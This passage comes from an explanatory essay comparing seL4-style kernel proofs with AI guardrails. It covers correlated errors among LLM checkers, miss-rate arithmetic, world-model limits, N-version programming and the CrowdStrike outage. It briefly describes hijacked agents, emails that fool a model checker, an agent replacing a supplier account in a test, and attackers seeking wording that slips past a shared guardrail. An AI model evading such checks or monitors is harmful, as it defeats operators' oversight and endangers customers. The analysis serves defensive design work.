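| CaMeL's interpreter and policy | Yes, for tool calls | The planner cannot change them | Far smaller than a model | Policy only | No |
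| Boundary in *Containment Verification* | By assumption | By assumption | Far smaller than a model | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary program around a model can pass all five tests, at least in principle. A large learned model can pass only the first two, and only with help from the system around it. seL4 could run a guardrail model as a separate program and make it the only route from the agents to their tools. The agents could then neither avoid the guardrail nor change its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. But they could still send it misleading text. A kernel keeps its page tables where hostile programs cannot write, but a guardrail has to read a hostile program's output to judge it.

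The missing specification is probably a deeper problem than size, although size is more obvious because language models have billions of parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful doesn't solve this, because nobody can reliably extract a black-box model's beliefs.

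Developers can replace "harmful" with something they can measure, such as a list of forbidden subjects. This may work well until a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy the measure, because the plans it finds may be harmful in ways the measure doesn't capture. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect that AI systems that are better at planning will need more accurate specifications. In a kernel, by contrast, a page of memory either belongs to a program or does not, regardless of how capable the program is.

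### What can be proved about a neural network

Verifiers can prove some things about neural networks, and a very small one shows how. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two internal units compute

a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x),

and its output is a + b. The quickest method follows the possible range of each value through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is a valid proof that the output never exceeds 2.

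In fact, the output never exceeds 1, but the quick method gives a higher limit because it doesn't account for a and b never both being positive. A verifier can find the tighter limit by checking two cases separately. If x is at least y, b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them, but the difficulty can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

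*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that even a language model with only a few billion parameters, which the speaker calls very small, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would make the proofs easier, but computers round their results, and the speaker points out that this rounding causes bugs in real models.

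AI may make longer proofs possible, as it did for xv6. It would help less with language models, because verifiers also need a precise property to prove. They usually check properties that relate a network's inputs to its outputs, as in the example above. They can check that an output never exceeds 1, but "the answer never helps a criminal" is not precise enough to prove.

Networks that control machines are more promising, because engineers can describe the machine with equations and define a safe state. Even so, Ammann's plan of May 2026 warns that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be out of reach. The programme hopes to use neural certificates instead. One kind is a function V that assigns every state of the system a number that is never negative. Suppose that, in every state outside the safe region,

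V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − 2.

A system that starts with V = 50 must then reach the safe region within 25 steps, since V would otherwise become negative. An AI can train a second network to compute V, and a small trusted checker can then confirm that the condition holds, which is much easier than finding V. The result still depends on the equations for the grid.

Designers can also leave the network unproved and verify the system around it. For example, engineers cannot specify exactly what a self-driving car's camera software should recognise as a pedestrian, but they can specify that the car must not hit anything. They can then have the system monitor whether the assumptions behind this guarantee still hold and switch to a simpler backup controller when they do not. The HACMS helicopter's geofence worked on a similar principle.

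### One miss in 10,000

A guardrail without a proof might still be very accurate. Suppose it catches all but one in 10,000 harmful inputs, and its misses are independent of each other. If it receives 100,000 harmful inputs, the chance that it lets at least one through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 99.995 percent.

If a trusted model misses one in 10,000 harmful inputs and receives 100,000 of them, it will miss ten on average. To reduce the chance of any miss to 1 percent, the miss rate would have to be about one in 10 million. To be 95 percent confident of that rate from tests alone, developers would need about 30 million harmful test inputs without a miss.

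The test inputs would also have to resemble what attackers send, which is hard to ensure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers do not choose inputs at random. If one finds an input that works, others can copy it, and the miss rate measured in testing is then a poor guide to how many attacks will succeed.

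A low error rate can be good enough if harmful inputs are rare and a miss does limited damage. With 100 harmful inputs instead of 100,000, the chance of at least one miss is about 1 percent. A company might accept that for small payments, but not for a machine that could make a dangerous virus.

A proof covers every input, so if its assumptions hold, an attacker will fail no matter how many inputs they try. A kernel needs this kind of assurance because a hostile program can make millions of system calls.

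A proof eliminates a checker's occasional misses, but where the specification is wrong, the checker fails every time. Suppose a proved checker allows payments only to accounts on the company's list of suppliers. If an agent has replaced a supplier's account on that list with the attacker's, as sometimes happened in Alhindi's test, the checker will approve every later payment to the attacker.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

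Kernel proofs need a model of a processor, while many of the proposals for AI need one of part of the world, and critics doubt that anyone can make such a model accurate enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early version of this objection from Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories.

Dickson (2024) makes a more practical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for faults in the program, but this did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so by that estimate even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of it.

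Biology is much harder to model. Dickson cites a leading 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may take years to show all its effects. The modellers would also need detailed data about the body, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) to map about a millionth of a human brain.

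Dickson asks how a buyer could know, even with a perfect model, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. seL4's users have a milder version of this problem when they choose a build option that the proofs do not cover. A user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a system can be unsafe even if its world model predicts well, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it carries out decisions.

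Supporters have several replies. One reader of Dickson's essay argues that stopping a machine from making certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a whole body, because a list of forbidden sequences is enough and is a precise specification. This seems right, but the guarantee then covers only the listed sequences, and critics worry mainly about new viruses.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

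(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 percent for 100 steps but less than 0.005 percent for 100,000. The longer plan might still be safe, but the guarantee would be useless. Short plans with frequent new checks are therefore much easier to guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long an AI may run before someone verifies it again. Dickson also accepts that proofs about approximate behaviour over short periods may be possible.

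Researchers may be able to measure ε instead of guessing it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a simplified model of an environment and measure how much it differs from the original. The paper presents general-purpose verifiable world models as a goal for future research.

A more ambitious reply is that an AI would have to predict the world accurately to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But that knowledge might exist only in the AI's parameters, where nobody can check it. The defender's task is also harder, because a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one that does.

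Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the model list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the proof cover all of it. This works for seL4 because its specification concerns only what happens inside the machine. It would work badly for advice or DNA, because almost anything can be used harmfully.

Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But someone still has to check those beliefs, as the 32-bit Arm crash in seL4 showed. A world model of human biology would involve far more assumptions to check than seL4's auditors had to examine.

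The two sides disagree less about what to do in the near future than their titles suggest. Dickson thinks developers should keep verifying the code of important AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that do not need a complicated specification, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

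## Is one trusted base safer than several?

Nobody can yet prove that an AI model judges actions correctly, so a developer might use two models and require both to approve each action. Engineers were debating whether such redundancy works long before language models existed.

People who favour a single base want it small enough to examine completely. In *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Ng quotes the seL4 team's 2009 view that a complete proof is the only known way to rule out programming errors. If the proof and its assumptions hold, a second kernel only adds code to trust. People who favour several components expect any one of them to fail eventually, and want the others to keep the system safe when it does. Which design is safer depends on how the components are connected and whether they fail for the same reasons.

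### Components in series and in parallel

Suppose two components each have a 1 percent chance of a dangerous fault, and the faults are independent. If a fault in either one is enough to cause harm, the components are in series, like the links of a chain. The chance of harm is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 percent.

If both must fail before any harm occurs, they are in parallel, and the chance is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent.

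Adding a driver that can overwrite the kernel's memory enlarges the trusted base, because an attacker who compromises either the driver or the kernel can break the isolation. If two guardrails must both approve every payment, an attacker has to get past both.

The same two guardrails are in series when the harm is a wrongly refused payment. If each independently rejects 2 percent of honest payments, together they reject nearly 4 percent. This higher rate is acceptable where refusing is safe. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a Swedish railway system that has two separately written programs and turns the signals red if they disagree.

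Where stopping is dangerous, engineers can run three programs and follow the majority, which they call N-version programming. If each program fails on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, at least two of the three fail on only about 0.03 percent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

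The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, that would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

One pair shows how large the effect could be. A program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests, and one from California failed 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about

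2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 2 tests.

They failed together on 325.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. One shared fault arose when programmers had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some calculated the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification. Although the programmers worked in isolation, they still found the same parts of the problem hard.

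The experiment used one problem and fairly short programs, mostly by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that calculations based on independence could overstate reliability, not that redundancy was useless.

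Later evidence supports that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using models from several companies to produce 48 working programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs contained the same error. They had to check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than necessary.

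Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Voting removed most of the isolated errors, but when two of the three programs made the same mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

Testing cannot show whether several trusted bases are safer than one when the software must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such high reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately developed versions of a program fail independently.

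### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so such models are not necessarily better at catching one another's remaining mistakes.

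Some of this overlap may come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

The effect is large when models act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Here it averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

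9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so ambiguous items alone probably don't explain the result.

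Comparing models in pairs can still understate the risk that all the models in a large panel fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. Seventeen is a small number, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

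Mixing models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five programs written by a mix of AI models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have given. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24 percent. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a problem for security because attackers look for such inputs.

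### Two checkers that share 5 percent of their misses

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 1 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.01 percent of harmful actions get past both. Now suppose that 5 percent of each checker's misses are shared, because both misunderstand the same kind of action. These shared misses make up 0.05 percent of all harmful actions. If the other misses are independent, they let about another 0.009 percent past both checkers (0.95% × 0.95%). The total is about 0.06 percent, six times the figure for fully independent checkers.

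Further checkers barely help if they all share the same blind spot:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 5% of misses are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0501% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.0500% |

Real models may overlap much more than this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If each has a miss rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

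p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

A ρ of 0.05 reproduces the 0.06 percent above. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to measure how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With p at 1 percent and ρ at 0.26, both checkers would miss about 0.27 percent. The second checker would catch nearly three-quarters of what the first one missed, compared with 99 percent if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because the models in the study had error rates far above 1 percent.

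Choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both models in a pair accepted a false statement. With one method, both accepted 8.9 percent of false statements when they came from different families and 9.8 percent when they came from the same one. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that each model's own accuracy matters more than its family.

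All of these figures describe inputs that nobody chose in order to defeat the checkers. An attacker would search for the shared misses.

### One update and 8.5 million crashed computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Companies installed it as an extra layer of defence, and for some attacks, an attacker might have had to defeat both Windows and the sensor. But part of the sensor ran in kernel mode, so a fault in either one was enough to crash the computer.

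CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of detection rule that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the last input, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked the 21st input. The sensor tried to read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

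A validator had checked the new rule before its release and approved it, because the validator also expected 21 inputs. The two components should have caught each other's errors, but they shared this false assumption. A proof of functional correctness would have exposed the fault if it covered both the sensor's code and its supply of inputs, but not if it assumed 21 inputs. seL4's proofs missed the cache fault on 32-bit Arm in the same way.

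CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for 78 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports that flights were grounded and that banks, hospitals and broadcasters were disrupted. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the sensors were working again.

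The fault was ordinary and involved no attacker. It caused so much damage because the same privileged program received the same data on millions of machines at almost the same time. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1 percent of those machines first and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. Microkernel designers propose the same remedy, because a crash in user mode need not stop the whole machine. CIO Dive describes the redesign as a joint effort with security companies and says everyone involved seems to recognise how hard it will be.

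### A flaw in every copy

A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but it does not protect against a flaw that is already on every machine. The flaw behind the crash on 32-bit Arm was in every version of seL4 until July 2026, but few of the world's computers run seL4. A similar flaw in a kernel as common as Windows could let one attacker stop a large part of the economy at once.

The equivalent flaw in a shared AI layer would be wording that gets a harmful action past the guardrail. Anyone who learned it could use it against every customer with the same model. Retraining might fix the flaw, but nobody could prove that it had not introduced another.

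Using different products spreads this risk but does not remove it. Suppose all hospitals use one product, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that stops every hospital. If half of them switch to an equally reliable, independent product, the chance that all hospitals stop in the same year falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least half of them stop rises from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. The average number of hospitals that stop each year stays the same. The change is worthwhile if the hospitals still working can take the others' patients. It does not help against an attacker who needs only one victim and can pick whichever product is weaker.

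### Who controls the updates?

Anyone who can replace a trusted component can also break it, so the people and systems that issue its updates belong to the trusted base. Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike decided when its customers received new detection rules. Afterwards, it introduced gradual releases and let customers choose when and where to install the rules. Microsoft also requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

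Customers who delay updates avoid a simultaneous failure but remain exposed to known attacks for longer. seL4 is close to this case, because each builder chooses a version and has to find out whether it needs a fix. With an AI layer on a provider's servers, by contrast, the provider could correct a mistake for every customer within minutes, or introduce one just as quickly.

A proof could reduce the supplier's power over a kernel. If a machine accepted only proof-carrying code, even the supplier could not install a version that violated a fixed specification. But the proof would not cover the configuration. CrowdStrike's faulty rule was data rather than code, and a new list of capabilities can likewise make a verified kernel allow something it should block. An AI guardrail has no precise specification to prove it against, so its users would depend on tests, gradual releases and quick rollback.

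### Several checks on one proved kernel

The two approaches can be combined. In a 2025 keynote that Ng quotes, Heiser said seL4 mostly guarantees isolation and gives only "limited assurance" that a system built on it is secure. Separate checks could provide some of the missing assurance.

In a payment system on seL4, for example, only a small program called the gate would have the capability to make payments. It would pay only if two checkers approved. One would be an ordinary program that compares the account number with a list of suppliers. The other would be a language model that checks the correspondence for signs of fraud. The kernel would stop the agents from going around the gate and a hijacked checker from altering the other. The gate could be simple enough to prove correct.

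Isolating the checkers does not make their mistakes independent. Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers don't leave diversity to chance, but look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design. That is a reason to pair a model with a list of approved accounts instead of a second model. An email cannot change which accounts the list allows, and the model may flag a suspicious request from a supplier on the list.

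| What goes wrong | Does the proved kernel help? | Do the two checkers help? |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent calls the bank directly | Yes | Not needed |
| A false email fools the model | No | Yes, if the account is not on the list |
| An attacker takes over one checker | Yes, by confining it | Yes, the other must still approve |
| The supplier list contains the attacker's account | No | Only if the model notices |
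| The processor or the kernel's unproved code has a flaw | No | Not if it exposes the gate |
| The operator installs the wrong policy | No | Probably not |

The whole system depends on the kernel and the gate, so a serious fault in either can defeat both checkers. Anything the checkers share, such as a processor, is also a common weakness. Running them on separate machines, as in Rushby's original design, would remove the weakness of a shared processor, but the machine with the gate would remain critical.

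A shared specification is harder to avoid. Both checkers need a definition of a legitimate payment, and if one person supplies it, both will inherit that person's mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe a project with two independent formal specifications, which were checked mathematically for inconsistencies before anyone wrote the programs. Another project used three specification languages, but the same person wrote all three specifications, so only the notation was independent.

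The operator decides which checkers to use, what they should allow and when to override them. The system can require a second person to approve these decisions. This protects against one dishonest or careless operator, but two people with the same training may overlook the same problem.
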